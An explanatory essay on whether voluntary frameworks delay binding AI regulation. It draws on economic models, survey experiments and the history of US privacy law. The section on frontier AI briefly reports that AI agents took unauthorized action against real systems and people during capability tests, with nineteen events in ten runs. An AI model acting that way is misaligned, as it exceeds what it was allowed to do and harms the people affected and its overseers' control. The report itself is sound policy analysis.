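# Do Voluntary Frameworks Delay Binding Rules? The Order of Regulation and AI Safety Obligations

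## What counts as a framework, a rule and a delay

Governments that face a new technology often publish principles, guidelines or voluntary codes before they pass laws. Guidance is quick to write and easy to revise, which helps while officials are still learning what the technology does. Critics suspect that it also reduces the pressure to legislate, so that laws come late or never. If a government publishes a set of principles for artificial intelligence (AI) today, will a duty that a court can enforce against an AI company arrive later than if the government had started with a bill?

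Two people can agree on every date in a country's regulatory history and still disagree about whether a voluntary framework delayed binding rules, because "framework", "rule" and "delay" each have several meanings in ordinary use.

### Frameworks and binding obligations

A *framework* is a set of principles, guidelines or voluntary commitments that a government has commissioned or endorsed and that is not in itself enforceable by a court or regulator. A *binding obligation* is a legal duty that an authority or court can enforce with penalties, orders or damages. The US executive order of June 2026 on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is a very clear example of a framework, because companies that decline to take part break no law. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) reports that companies may submit unreleased models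 for a government risk assessment up to 30 days before they release them to trusted partners, and that the order rules out mandatory licensing.

Lawyers more often speak of soft law and hard law. Soft law is a broader idea than a voluntary framework. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* defines it as a programme that creates "substantial expectations that are not directly enforceable by the government", and a company or charity can write one without government involvement. Researchers at Arizona State University found 634 such programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019. Public bodies created 36% of them, and alliances that included governments created another 21%. Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mention any means of enforcement or implementation.

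Newer figures support the same conclusion. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in the primary texts of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of these provisions are in binding law. Japan and Kenya have provisions on all four subjects but no binding law on any of them.

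A jurisdiction is *framework-first* on a problem if it adopts a framework before any binding obligation, and *rule-first* if it adopts a binding obligation before any framework. The labels apply to each problem separately, so a government can be rule-first on personal data and framework-first on AI safety.

An instrument's title doesn't reliably show whether it is a voluntary framework or a binding rule. South Korea's 2025 Framework Act on AI is a statute that places risk-management duties on AI businesses. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from member states. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the treaty leaves each state to give effect to its principles in domestic law. Until a state does that, a company there may have no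 new duty.

Some instruments fall between binding and non-binding. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes a long disagreement among scholars about how to classify them. Many lawyers sort every text into one category or the other. Others grade a text by how precise its rules are, how strongly it obliges, and how much power it gives a third party to decide disputes. Grading better explains why some voluntary texts change behaviour and others don't. But the two-way split is more useful for measuring delay, which requires the date the duty began.

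The cybersecurity framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2014 is hard to classify as either voluntary or binding. It began as voluntary guidance, but from 2017 federal agencies had to report how they were implementing it, and an agency that did badly risked cuts to its technology budget. Ohio, Utah and several other states then gave organisations a legal defence in data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes followed a recognised standard such as NIST's. Liu notes that the framework is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure. It is therefore almost binding on federal agencies, but for a company in Ohio it remains a framework by the definitions above, because nobody can fine the company for ignoring it.

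Companies choose whether to sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the duties behind it come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. The Act lets companies rely on the code to demonstrate that they comply, but this protects them less than a formal presumption of compliance would. Schwab and colleagues point out that the Act grants that presumption only to companies that follow official "harmonised" technical standards, and that no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models.

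Sandboxes fit the split badly too. In a sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms test products under supervision. The firms are still subject to the law, though often with some rules relaxed. The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts AI policy documents into hard and soft law but files sandboxes under "other".

### Five dates

A law that grew out of a framework has at least five dates, and people arguing about delay tend to switch between them. An invented country can illustrate the problem.

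| Date | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | February 2017 | A minister appoints an expert group on AI |
| Publication | June 2018 | The group publishes its principles |
| Enactment | June 2020 | Parliament adopts an act on the same matter |
| Application | January 2023 | Companies must start to obey the act |
| First enforcement | February 2025 | The regulator fines a company |

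The length of a delay depends on which events mark its start and end, so two different figures can both be correct. A minister defending the record gets two years by counting from publication to enactment, while a campaigner gets eight by counting from the expert group's appointment to the first fine.

One measure of delay, the *lag to enactment*, runs from a framework's publication to the adoption of a binding law on the same matter, which is 24 months in the example. Another, the *lag to application*, runs from publication to the day companies must obey the law, which is 55 months. The lag to application is usually the one that matters to the people the law is meant to protect, although some companies prepare early.

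Even the application date can make a government look faster than it was, because a duty may apply before anyone is ready to enforce it. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and left much of the enforcement to national authorities. *Most EU countries won't have national AI laws ready before 2026* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on a European Commission survey from that October, in which two of the 17 member states that answered had passed the domestic legislation they needed.

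The starting date is also hard to choose, because governments revise frameworks and each revision gives another possible date. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024, so a critic can measure the delay from 2019 and a defender from 2024. A rule-first country has no framework publication date at all, so comparing it with a framework-first country requires a starting event that both share, such as the arrival of the technology.

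*Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, tries to measure delay from the date developers announce a new AI capability. The recognition lag is the time until a government first formally acknowledges that capability, and the response lag is the time from then to a binding rule. The essay found no standard method to copy, and its results depend heavily on the method chosen. China's median total lag, for example, is about 10 months by one calculation and 31 by another. The figures rest on one person's coding of six milestones, so they deserve little weight individually, and their sensitivity to method is more informative.

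The essay's window closes at the end of 2025, when the United States and the United Kingdom each had too few binding rules for a median lag to be calculated. Statisticians call a case censored if the outcome, here a binding rule, has not occurred by the end of the window. Any count of this kind has to account for censored cases, because leaving them out would make the average lag between framework and rule look too short.

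### Four outcomes

Once a framework exists, its relation to later law can go four ways.

In a *conversion*, lawmakers later write the framework's content into binding law. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights back to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drew up in 2019. This is good evidence about where the content came from, but not about whether the guidelines delayed the law, since a conversion can be slow and the same content might have become law sooner in some other way.

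*Displacement*, the outcome critics fear, occurs when a framework lowers the demand for binding law, so that the law comes later or never. Marchant, who supports soft law, concedes in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that organisations sometimes use voluntary measures as "whitewashing", to make it look as though someone is dealing with a problem when no one is. But whitewashing displaces a law only if it persuades the people who would otherwise have legislated.

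*Dilution* occurs when binding law arrives, perhaps on time, but requires less than it would have without the framework. It is harder to detect because a study that looks only at dates would count this as a success. Finding it requires comparing an early draft with the final act, or one country's duty with that of its neighbour.

A framework can also remain in use alongside the law. Some statutes use NIST's cybersecurity framework as a standard, and the EU's code of practice explains in detail how to meet a general duty.

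A single framework can have more than one of these outcomes. Lawmakers may convert half of it and leave the rest as guidance, and what looks like displacement in the fifth year can turn into conversion in the ninth. Shaffer and Pollack point out that in international law, states, companies and campaigners use soft law sometimes to build on hard law and sometimes to undermine it. The same applies here, so anyone claiming displacement needs to identify who acted, such as a minister who shelved a bill or a company that used the code to argue against one.

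### Why a long lag does not prove delay

The lag to application is *A* − *P*, where *P* is the date the framework was published and *A* is the date the binding duty applied. The delay is *A* − *A\**, where *A\** is the date the duty would have applied if the government had never published a framework. Anyone can look up *P* and *A*, but not *A\**, because it is hypothetical.

In the invented country, the duty applied in January 2023 (*A*). The lag is 55 months whether the framework delayed the duty or brought it forward. If parliament was ready to legislate in 2018, and companies would have had to obey by January 2021 without the expert group's principles, then the framework delayed the duty by two years. If a bill in 2018 would have failed, and the next chance after an election would have led to a duty in January 2026, then the framework brought it forward by three years.

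Collecting more cases does not fix this by itself, because governments do not choose frameworks at random. They may choose one when a law could not pass. President Obama's administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012 as a voluntary blueprint and promised to work with Congress to make it law. A draft bill followed in 2015. Industry called it excessive, advocacy groups said it was full of loopholes, and, as Liu recounts, it found no sponsor. Someone simply counting cases would record a framework followed by no law and might blame the framework. Yet a bill that no member of Congress would sponsor in 2015 might well have failed in 2012 too, in which case a voluntary blueprint was the only option left. This seems the more natural reading, but it isn't certain, because three years of voluntary process could also have used up whatever interest in a law there was at the start.

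Selection can also create the opposite bias. A government that has already decided to legislate may publish guidelines as a first draft. When the law follows quickly, the guidelines appear to have sped it up even though they did not.

Comparing a single duty across several countries, some of which started with a voluntary framework and others with a binding rule, reduces the uncertainty because the subject stays fixed. But those countries had different laws to begin with. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about 120 days after its launch because it could use powers it already had under the EU's general data protection law. That speed is little evidence of whether Italy started with a framework or a rule for AI.

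Another approach is to compare subjects within one country, so that at least the legislature and courts are the same. Liu does this with cybersecurity and privacy in the United States. Both began with voluntary texts from the same administration, but only the cybersecurity text became binding. According to Liu, this is because the executive branch controlled federal agencies' budgets and contracts but had no similar power over companies that collect consumer data. If that is right, having a framework did not decide the outcome in either case. But two subjects are a very small sample, and privacy was more divisive in Congress than cybersecurity.

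The most direct evidence of delay is a government citing a voluntary framework as its reason for not legislating. For example, a minister might tell parliament that a bill is unnecessary because companies are following the voluntary code. But a minister who never wanted a bill can use the code as an excuse, so such a statement is strongest as evidence when the same government had earlier planned to legislate or a draft bill already existed. The absence of such a statement is weak evidence either way.

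### Lost time and frontier AI

A delay of a few years does more damage when the hazard changes in the meantime, as it does with frontier AI. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) taking unauthorized action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

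The same pace is a reason for caution about early statutes, since a bill can be out of date before it leaves committee. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no provisions for general-purpose models, and legislators had to write a new chapter after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Still, the invented country's 55 months are a long time at this pace. A 55-month period ending in July 2026 would have begun in December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT's release.

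## Why a framework might slow a law or speed it up

A voluntary framework cannot stop a parliament from legislating, so it can delay a law only if people who would have pushed for the law, such as voters, campaign groups or officials, decide that the effort is no longer worth it. Economists have modelled this decision since the 1990s, mostly with pollution in mind, and other researchers have tested parts of it in surveys.

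### Making a campaign not worth its cost

The best-known model comes from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), which set out to explain why American companies were cutting toxic emissions when no law required it. In the first of its three stages, companies choose how much voluntary restraint to adopt, possibly none, with the public's likely reaction in mind. In the second, the public sees that choice and decides whether a campaign is worth organising. If it organises one, both sides lobby the government, and their lobbying determines how much further restraint the law will demand. In the third, the companies produce and sell under whatever restraint they chose or the law imposed.

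A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a voluntary offer can prevent a campaign for a law. Suppose a campaign would win a law requiring 10 units of restraint, each worth 1 to the public, and would cost the public 3 to organise. The public's net benefit would be 10 − 3 = 7. If companies volunteer 7 units, the public gets the same net benefit without campaigning, so it has no reason to start. The companies avoid 3 units of restraint and whatever they would have spent on lobbying.

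In the full model, the companies have to offer more than this, because voluntary restraint also changes what a campaign could win. Under the paper's main assumptions, each voluntary unit reduces the restraint that the law would add, but by less than one unit, so the total after a campaign goes up. If it goes up by 0.2 for each voluntary unit, and companies volunteer *V* units, a campaign would bring the total to 10 + 0.2*V*. The offer stops the campaign only if *V* is at least 10 + 0.2*V* − 3, so the companies must volunteer at least 8.75 units. The public then gets 8.75, compared with the 7 it would have been left with after a campaign against companies that had volunteered nothing. The companies give up 8.75 instead of the 10 the law would have required. Maxwell and colleagues prove that when companies stop a campaign this way, both sides are always better off than they would have been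 with the law. The proof depends on lobbying by one side having little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works.

So a framework can displace a law and still leave both parties better off. This is little reassurance to anyone who values the binding duty for its own sake, perhaps because it also protects people who had no part in the bargain.

The outcome depends heavily on the cost of organising. In the example, suppose each unit of restraint costs the companies 1 and fighting a campaign costs them 1 more, so a campaign costs them 11 in total.

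| Cost of organising | Offer needed to stop the campaign | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | Companies fight, and a law requires 10 units |
| 1 | 11.25 | Companies fight, and a law requires 10 units |
| 3 | 8.75 | Companies volunteer 8.75 units, and no law comes |
| 6 | 5 | Companies volunteer 5 units, and no law comes |
| 10 or more | 0 | Companies do nothing, and no law comes |

When organising costs are very high, nobody would campaign anyway, so companies have no reason to offer anything. When they are very low, an offer good enough to prevent a campaign may be more expensive for companies than fighting one. Whether companies stop making offers at low organising costs depends on how much the two sides would spend on lobbying, and in some versions of the model an offer benefits companies even when organising is free. Maxwell and colleagues warn governments that subsidising consumer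 advocates could make campaigning cheaper and so replace a decent voluntary programme with a costlier law. For someone who wants binding duties, the same result is a reason to subsidise advocates.

Companies also have to coordinate, because each would like the others to make the offer. An industry whose members act separately can therefore stop campaigns only over a narrower range of organising costs. For this reason, the paper favours letting competitors agree on voluntary limits, and notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held conferences to promote joint action under one of its voluntary programmes. By the same logic, a government that brings an industry together to sign a framework does the coordinating for it, which makes it easier for the framework to displace a law.

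To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues compared releases of 17 toxic chemicals across US states from 1987 to 1992. They used membership in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a measure of how credible the threat of regulation was. States with more members per head had lower releases per dollar of industrial output, even after the analysis corrected for a possible effect of pollution on membership. This is decent evidence that a threat of law produces voluntary restraint, but it doesn't show whether the restraint then prevented any laws, which is the step that matters for delay.

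### When companies can withdraw the offer

The finding that both sides gain depends on an assumption the paper mentions only briefly, that the voluntary restraint is binding. In the paper's examples, a company builds a cleaner process into its factory or sells an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs a forest. Advertising can also tie a company's image to a promise so closely that the company cannot back out.

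Most voluntary frameworks do not prevent companies from changing their commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a review of AI governance schemes, notes that frontier AI developers revise their safety commitments unilaterally. It cites a revision by Anthropic that outside observers called a significant weakening.

In the simple version of the example, an offer of 7 units stops the campaign. If the companies cut their restraint to zero a year later, the public can still organise at a cost of 3 and win 10, so it loses that year plus however long the law then takes. It loses more if the cost of campaigning has risen because activists have found other work and journalists have moved on. If a second campaign would cost 8, the public would gain only 2 from it, so companies could prevent it by keeping just 2 of their 7 units of restraint. A group that has stayed together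 can restart at a lower cost, so companies have to stay closer to their original offer.

A public that expected the withdrawal would have rejected the offer, and the promise would have caused no delay. So a revocable framework delays law only to the extent that people believe it will last or don't consider whether it will. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* later addressed timing directly with a dynamic economic model that includes regulators, boycotts and self-regulation. In that model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

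### Testing the effect on voters, activists and officials

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voters, environmental activists and government officials in the United States lose interest in a law once companies act voluntarily. The activists included 2,374 members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation charity. To find others, the researchers co-sponsored an online climate petition and later emailed 10,710 of the people who signed it.

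The experiments covered six issues, of which bluefin tuna is typical. Participants first read arguments for and against a US ban on selling the fish and said whether the government should impose one. They then imagined that every tuna company had voluntarily agreed to stay out of part of the waters where bluefin live (40% in a "deep" version of the programme, 20% in a "shallow" one), and answered again. In another scenario, only half of the companies joined.

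Relatively modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, most strongly when the whole industry took part. For neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, the shallow version of the programme offered farmers free training in safe application. Malhotra and colleagues describe this as going only slightly beyond the existing rules, which already required labels to explain safe use.

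Two features of the design probably make displacement look easier than it is. The same people answered nearly the same question several times with only the voluntary programme changed, which draws attention to the programme. The scenarios also stipulate that companies keep their promise, whereas a person judging a real framework has to guess whether they will.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They ran two studies of contested practices that companies sometimes adopt under pressure from activists, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They expected that people would either conclude that companies were already handling the problem or notice for the first time a problem that needed a law. Announced changes to company practice could increase support for legislation, though the effect depended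 on people's politics. The researchers suggest that legislators use company endorsements in their public information campaigns.

The studies differ partly in how much of the industry takes part. A law can add more when only individual companies have made an announcement than when every company has joined. Government frameworks usually aim for the whole industry, so they would be closer to the condition in which Malhotra and colleagues found the most displacement.

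But *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) found little evidence of that effect in two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. In the first, reading about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for a bottle-deposit law. The second used neonicotinoids, the issue on which the earlier study had found the largest drop in support. Reading about Walmart's efforts raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. The researchers also repeated the earlier study's whole-industry scenario and found no effect in the full sample, and a drop of less than two points among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information.

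The small total effects seem to combine two larger reactions that nearly cancel. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, and people who thought this supported regulation more. But participants who read about the efforts also thought someone was already fixing the problem, and people who thought that supported regulation less. Which reaction is stronger may well differ from case to case.

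*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment that gave people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. The offer did not reduce their support for climate regulation, as measured by political donations and voting intentions, and a repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results. This evidence bears on frameworks only indirectly, because investing one's own money differs from reading about a company's promise.

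Voters say they prefer binding rules on AI. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of US voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found in a survey experiment in seven countries that citizens generally prefer public governance to private self-regulation. However, asking people to choose between the two options doesn't measure how much an existing framework would weaken their interest in a law.

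Together, the experiments make it unlikely that frameworks delay laws mainly by calming the general public. They are weaker evidence about activists and officials, because the later ones sampled the general population. Kim and colleagues say their work reveals little about companies that lobby regulators directly, or about campaigners who switch from seeking laws to pressuring companies.

### Bargains between officials and companies

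An official can drop a law without any change in public opinion. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, model a regulator who chooses how hard to push a law through the legislature. More effort raises *p*, the probability that the law passes, but also costs more. The regulator's best choice satisfies

γ′(*p*) = *U*(*q*\*) − *U*(*r*)

where *r* is the restraint that the company has already adopted, *q*\* is the best level for society, *U* is the value of each level to society and γ is the cost of the regulator's effort. The regulator keeps pushing until a little more probability costs as much as it is worth. Voluntary restraint reduces what the law would add (the right-hand side), so the regulator pushes less and *p* falls.

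Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law is worth 10 to the regulator and that the effort needed for a chance *p* of passing it subtracts 10*p*². The regulator's best *p* is 0.5 if the company has done nothing, and 0.3 if the company has already delivered 4 of the 10. If the regulator can try once a year at those odds, which the paper doesn't assume, the average wait for a law rises from two years to a little over three.

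The regulator in this model can also negotiate a voluntary agreement with the company before trying to legislate, promising no further policy in return. Both sides accept because the company gets a weaker target than the ideal law would set, and the regulator gets a certain result without a fight in the legislature. But the terms depend on how seriously the company takes the threat of a law. A company that restrains itself early weakens that threat and then negotiates a softer deal, which leaves society worse off than if the company had done nothing beforehand. If voluntary agreements are not available, early self-restraint improves welfare. The harmful effect also disappears if the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not its chance of passing, so the result depends on a fairly specific view of how officials get laws passed.

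German industry and the federal government struck a bargain of this kind in the 1990s. In March 1995 the country's main industry associations declared that they would try to cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by up to 20% by 2005, compared with 1987. Helmut Kohl's government had been preparing an ordinance to make companies use their waste heat, and politicians were also debating an energy tax. The government shelved the ordinance and gave the voluntary pledge priority over the tax. In 1996 industry moved the baseline to 1990 and accepted outside monitoring. Germany introduced an ecological tax on energy in April 1999, after a change of government, and manufacturers at first paid only a fifth of the standard rate on electricity and heating fuels.

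The 49-month lag from declaration to tax cannot all be attributed to the declaration. Kohl's government wanted any energy tax to be European, and a European tax had been stuck since the Commission proposed one in 1992. Even without the declaration, a national tax might well have had to wait for a new government. The case for displacement is stronger for the waste-heat ordinance, because officials were already working on it and dropped it in exchange for the declaration. The reduced rate for manufacturers could be dilution, though industry would have demanded a discount anyway, arguing that it had to compete with foreign companies.

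### The case for starting with a framework

Supporters of frameworks doubt that a good law was available when the framework appeared. They start from the pacing problem, the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast law does. A statute needs drafting, committee time and votes, and often a second round of detailed rules before anyone has to obey it. Correcting a mistake means repeating much of this process. Marchant, who helped popularise the term, argues that AI moves too fast for it. Soft law is quick to issue and revise, and it lets officials and companies try several versions at once and apply them across borders. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez catalogued 634 soft law programmes for AI, which shows at least that organisations use soft law often. John Villasenor made a compatible argument for Brookings in 2020, saying that soft law complements regulation rather than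 replacing it.

Supporters who argue for acting quickly still need to explain how a framework would bring binding law sooner. Several explanations are plausible.

A voluntary framework may speed up a law by helping officials learn what the law should say. A statute written early can rest on a mistaken picture of the technology, as the first draft of the AI Act did. If officials spend two years trying out definitions and tests in a voluntary scheme, they may save those years later. But they learn very little from a scheme under which companies report nothing.

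A framework also gives legislators definitions and procedures that companies already use and that drafters can copy into law. Opponents then find it harder to call a duty unworkable, because much of the industry already performs it. The AI Act, for example, took some of its content from the EU's 2019 expert guidelines.

A company that bears the cost of a voluntary standard has a reason to support a law that makes its rivals bear it too. Dana and Nadler cite earlier work on companies that adopt costly measures to trigger tougher regulation and raise their competitors' costs. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) also finds that companies can gain from regulation. In its analysis, one company builds a general AI model, another adapts it for a particular use, and both invest in safety. Under some legal minimum standards, both companies earn more than they would without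 regulation, and the technology is safer, because each can count on the other's investment. Rational developers might therefore ask for a law.

In the same model, if the minimum standard is too weak, the general developer can cut its own investment, and the technology ends up less safe than with no law at all. A quick law is therefore not always better than a later one, so dates alone are a poor measure of success. For the same reason, a watered-down duty could in principle be worse than no duty.

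A framework can also speed up a law by failing publicly. In 1998 European carmakers agreed with the European Commission to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. Fleckinger and Glachant use this agreement and the parallel ones with Japanese and Korean manufacturers as their example of a negotiated agreement. The industry missed the target, and in 2009 the EU adopted binding limits. Because the agreement set a numerical target and a deadline, its failure was hard to dispute. Critics can still argue that the agreement delayed binding limits by eleven years, and the record alone does not establish whether the EU would have agreed on a limit in 1998.

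The main weakness in the case for frameworks is that it depends on somebody returning to the subject. Officials who can update guidance every year can also keep updating it and never legislate. Companies can also use a voluntary programme as a reason to do no more. According to a source that Maxwell and colleagues cite, at least one member of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, Union Carbide, used its code this way.

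### Frameworks that appear because a law has failed

In the arguments so far, a credible threat of law has driven the voluntary offer. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000), a later paper by two of the same economists, argues that many voluntary programmes arise where there is hardly any threat. It starts with the tax on the energy content of fuels that President Clinton's new administration proposed in 1993. Lobbyists had begun to organise against the tax a month before he took office, and business groups formed an alliance of 1,400 lobbies. By June the proposal was full of exemptions and faced defeat in the Senate, and the White House withdrew it.

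In October 1993 the administration published a Climate Change Action Plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes. An environmentalist complained that it held "no prospect of hammers or sticks" if the voluntary measures failed. The United States missed the plan's goal of returning greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. A case study of one participant, Johnson & Johnson, found that the company joined mainly for the government's technical advice, free software and information on how other companies had saved money.

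Lyon and Maxwell build this order of events into their model. Companies may first act on their own to prevent a law. The regulator can then propose a tax, which is less likely to pass the more it would cost the industry. Only if the tax fails does the regulator offer a voluntary agreement with a subsidy. A framework at this stage doesn't delay a law, because the law has already failed. This may also have been true of the Obama administration's privacy blueprint.

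It can be hard to tell whether a threat of law lay behind a framework. One example is the EPA's 33/50 programme, a voluntary scheme to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals. In 1998 Maxwell and colleagues suggested that the programme may have signalled a growing threat of federal regulation. In 2000 Lyon and Maxwell wrote that no substantial threat seemed to lie behind it, and that by most accounts it grew out of requests by large polluters that wanted official recognition for cuts they were already making. None of the current and former EPA officials they interviewed mentioned threats of regulation as important. Interviews with officials are better evidence than an inference from emissions data, although former officials may not be neutral about why their agency chose a voluntary route.

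### Signs that distinguish displacement, conversion and selection

The documents of a case differ depending on which of the three explanations is true. *Selection* here means the government chose a framework because a law could not pass.

| Where to look | Displacement | Conversion | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the framework | A draft law exists and has a realistic chance | Officials present the framework as preparation for a law | A bill has failed, or nobody will sponsor one |
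| When the framework appears | Officials stop drafting and give the framework as the reason | Drafting continues or starts on a stated date | Officials say they lack the votes or the legal powers |
| What companies do | They cite the framework against a bill | They accept a law that binds their rivals too | They had already defeated the law, and join for the benefits |
| What campaigners do | They drop the bill or move to other issues | They ask legislators to adopt the framework's text | They go on asking for a law, without success |
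| If the framework collapses | The bill comes back | The collapse becomes an argument for finishing the law | Nothing follows |

The most useful of these signs is the state of the bill before the framework appeared. Germany was still preparing its waste-heat ordinance when its voluntary scheme began, which points to displacement. The American energy tax had already failed before the voluntary scheme there began, which points to selection.

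The collapse of a voluntary framework is the closest thing to an experiment on whether it was delaying a law. If the framework was reducing demand for a law, that demand should grow when it fails, but if a law never had enough votes, the failure should change little. The test works best when the legislature stays the same. The German tax of 1999 followed an election, so it is impossible to say how much of the change came from disappointment with the declaration and how much from the new majority.

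Conversion is the easiest to establish, because a researcher can compare the wording of the framework and the statute. To find out whether the framework also caused a delay, the researcher has to look for an earlier bill that the ministry shelved in favour of the framework.

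## Data protection: one set of principles, two outcomes

Data protection law limits what organisations may do with information about people. In the early 1970s, officials in the United States and Europe drew up very similar principles for computerised records. European authorities now enforce such principles against nearly every company, while American authorities enforce them against federal agencies and a few industries. Congress has never passed a general privacy law for private firms.

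### From the 1973 principles to the Privacy Act

In 1972 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) began to study how computers were changing record-keeping. It heard more than 100 witnesses, and HEW published its conclusions in mid-1973 as *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. The committee proposed five principles, which became known as *fair information practices*. Under these principles, no system of personal records may be secret. People must be able to find out what their records contain and how organisations use them, refuse new uses, and correct mistakes. Organisations must make sure the data are reliable enough for their purpose and take precautions against misuse.

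The committee wanted Congress to write the principles into a code for every automated system of personal data, public or private, with criminal penalties and a right for individuals to sue. Until the code passed, the committee urged private organisations to apply the safeguards voluntarily.

Congress enacted only part of this. Senator Sam Ervin's original bill also covered private organisations, but the Privacy Act that became law on 31 December 1974 was aimed at federal agencies. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* lists the HEW report among the more significant influences on the Act. Agencies now had to tell people what authority they had for requesting information, and let them inspect and correct their records (Creative Computing, 1976). For the private sector, Congress set up a study commission, which reported in 1977 and preferred separate measures for different industries.

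Conversion into binding rules took about 18 months for federal agencies. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 already covered credit bureaus, but most other companies could choose whether to follow the principles. Control Data, a computer manufacturer, publicly endorsed all five, according to Creative Computing. Such endorsements probably don't explain why Congress left companies out in 1974, because organised self-regulation of privacy barely existed yet. Congress was reluctant to regulate business before studying it, which looks more like selection than displacement.

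### Voluntary guidelines for companies

The OECD adopted non-binding privacy guidelines in September 1980. They expanded the principles to eight, adding, for example, a limit on how much data an organisation may collect. Sweden, West Germany, France and several other members had passed privacy laws by then, and governments feared that differences between those laws would obstruct the flow of data that banks and insurers depended on. The United States accepted the guidelines without passing a law to apply them to companies.

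Internet commerce revived the question. In July 1997 the White House published a framework for electronic commerce whose privacy principles built on the OECD's. It said it preferred industry's own efforts to regulation, but promised that if they did not protect privacy effectively, "we will reevaluate this policy". In an accompanying directive, printed in the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents Volume 33, Number 27* (1997), President Clinton told agencies to encourage self-regulation wherever appropriate. Companies were pleased, and in American Banker's *U.S. Softens Its Tough On-Line Privacy Stand*, the chief executive of Experian, a credit bureau, called the remarks of Clinton's adviser Ira Magaziner "refreshing".

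### The FTC waits for industry, 1998 to 2000

In March 1998, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, searched more than 1,400 websites to check whether self-regulation was working. Among commercial sites in general, 92% collected personal information, 14% posted any notice of what they did with it, and 2% posted a comprehensive privacy policy. Of 212 sites aimed at children, 89% collected information from children, and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it.

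In June 1998 the FTC asked Congress for a law on children's data. Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights* reports that Representative Billy Tauzin, who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, warned the rest of the industry to write new voluntary guidelines or risk having Congress do it for them. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act that October, and websites have had to obey it since April 2000.

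For adults' data, the FTC gave companies a deadline. In *Consumer Privacy on the World Wide Web*, its chairman, Pitofsky (1998), told Congress in July that more government authority would be "appropriate and necessary" unless industry had broad and effective programmes by the end of the year. He also presented a model statute that would require commercial websites to give notice of their practices, offer a choice about further uses of data, let people access their own data, and keep data reasonably secure. A company that followed an approved industry code would count as complying.

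The deadline resembled a *trigger*, meaning a preset date or condition at which binding rules replace a voluntary scheme. But only Congress could pass the statute, and the FTC did not have to ask for it again in January.

Industry moved quickly. The Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition that grew to more than eighty companies and trade associations, had announced guidelines on 22 June 1998. Other organisations licensed seals for display on websites that followed a privacy code. Two industry-funded surveys in March 1999 and an FTC survey in early 2000 measured the results.

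| Share of websites that | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post any privacy disclosure (broad sample) | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Address notice, choice, access and security (broad sample) | not reported | 10% | 20% |
| Post any privacy disclosure (about 100 most popular sites) | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Address notice, choice, access and security (about 100 most popular sites) | not reported | 22% | 42% |

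The jump from 14% to 66% exaggerates the improvement, because the 1998 sample came from all registered commercial sites and the later samples came from busy sites. The figures for the most popular sites are easier to compare. They show that large companies learned to post notices but were much slower to offer the other three protections.

By July 1999 the deadline had passed seven months earlier. The largest seal programme, TRUSTe, had just over 500 licensees, and one of its rivals had put seals on 42 sites. Yet in its next report to Congress, *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), the FTC called legislation "not appropriate at this time", citing the industry's effort and the progress since 1998. One of the four commissioners, Sheila Anthony, partly dissented.

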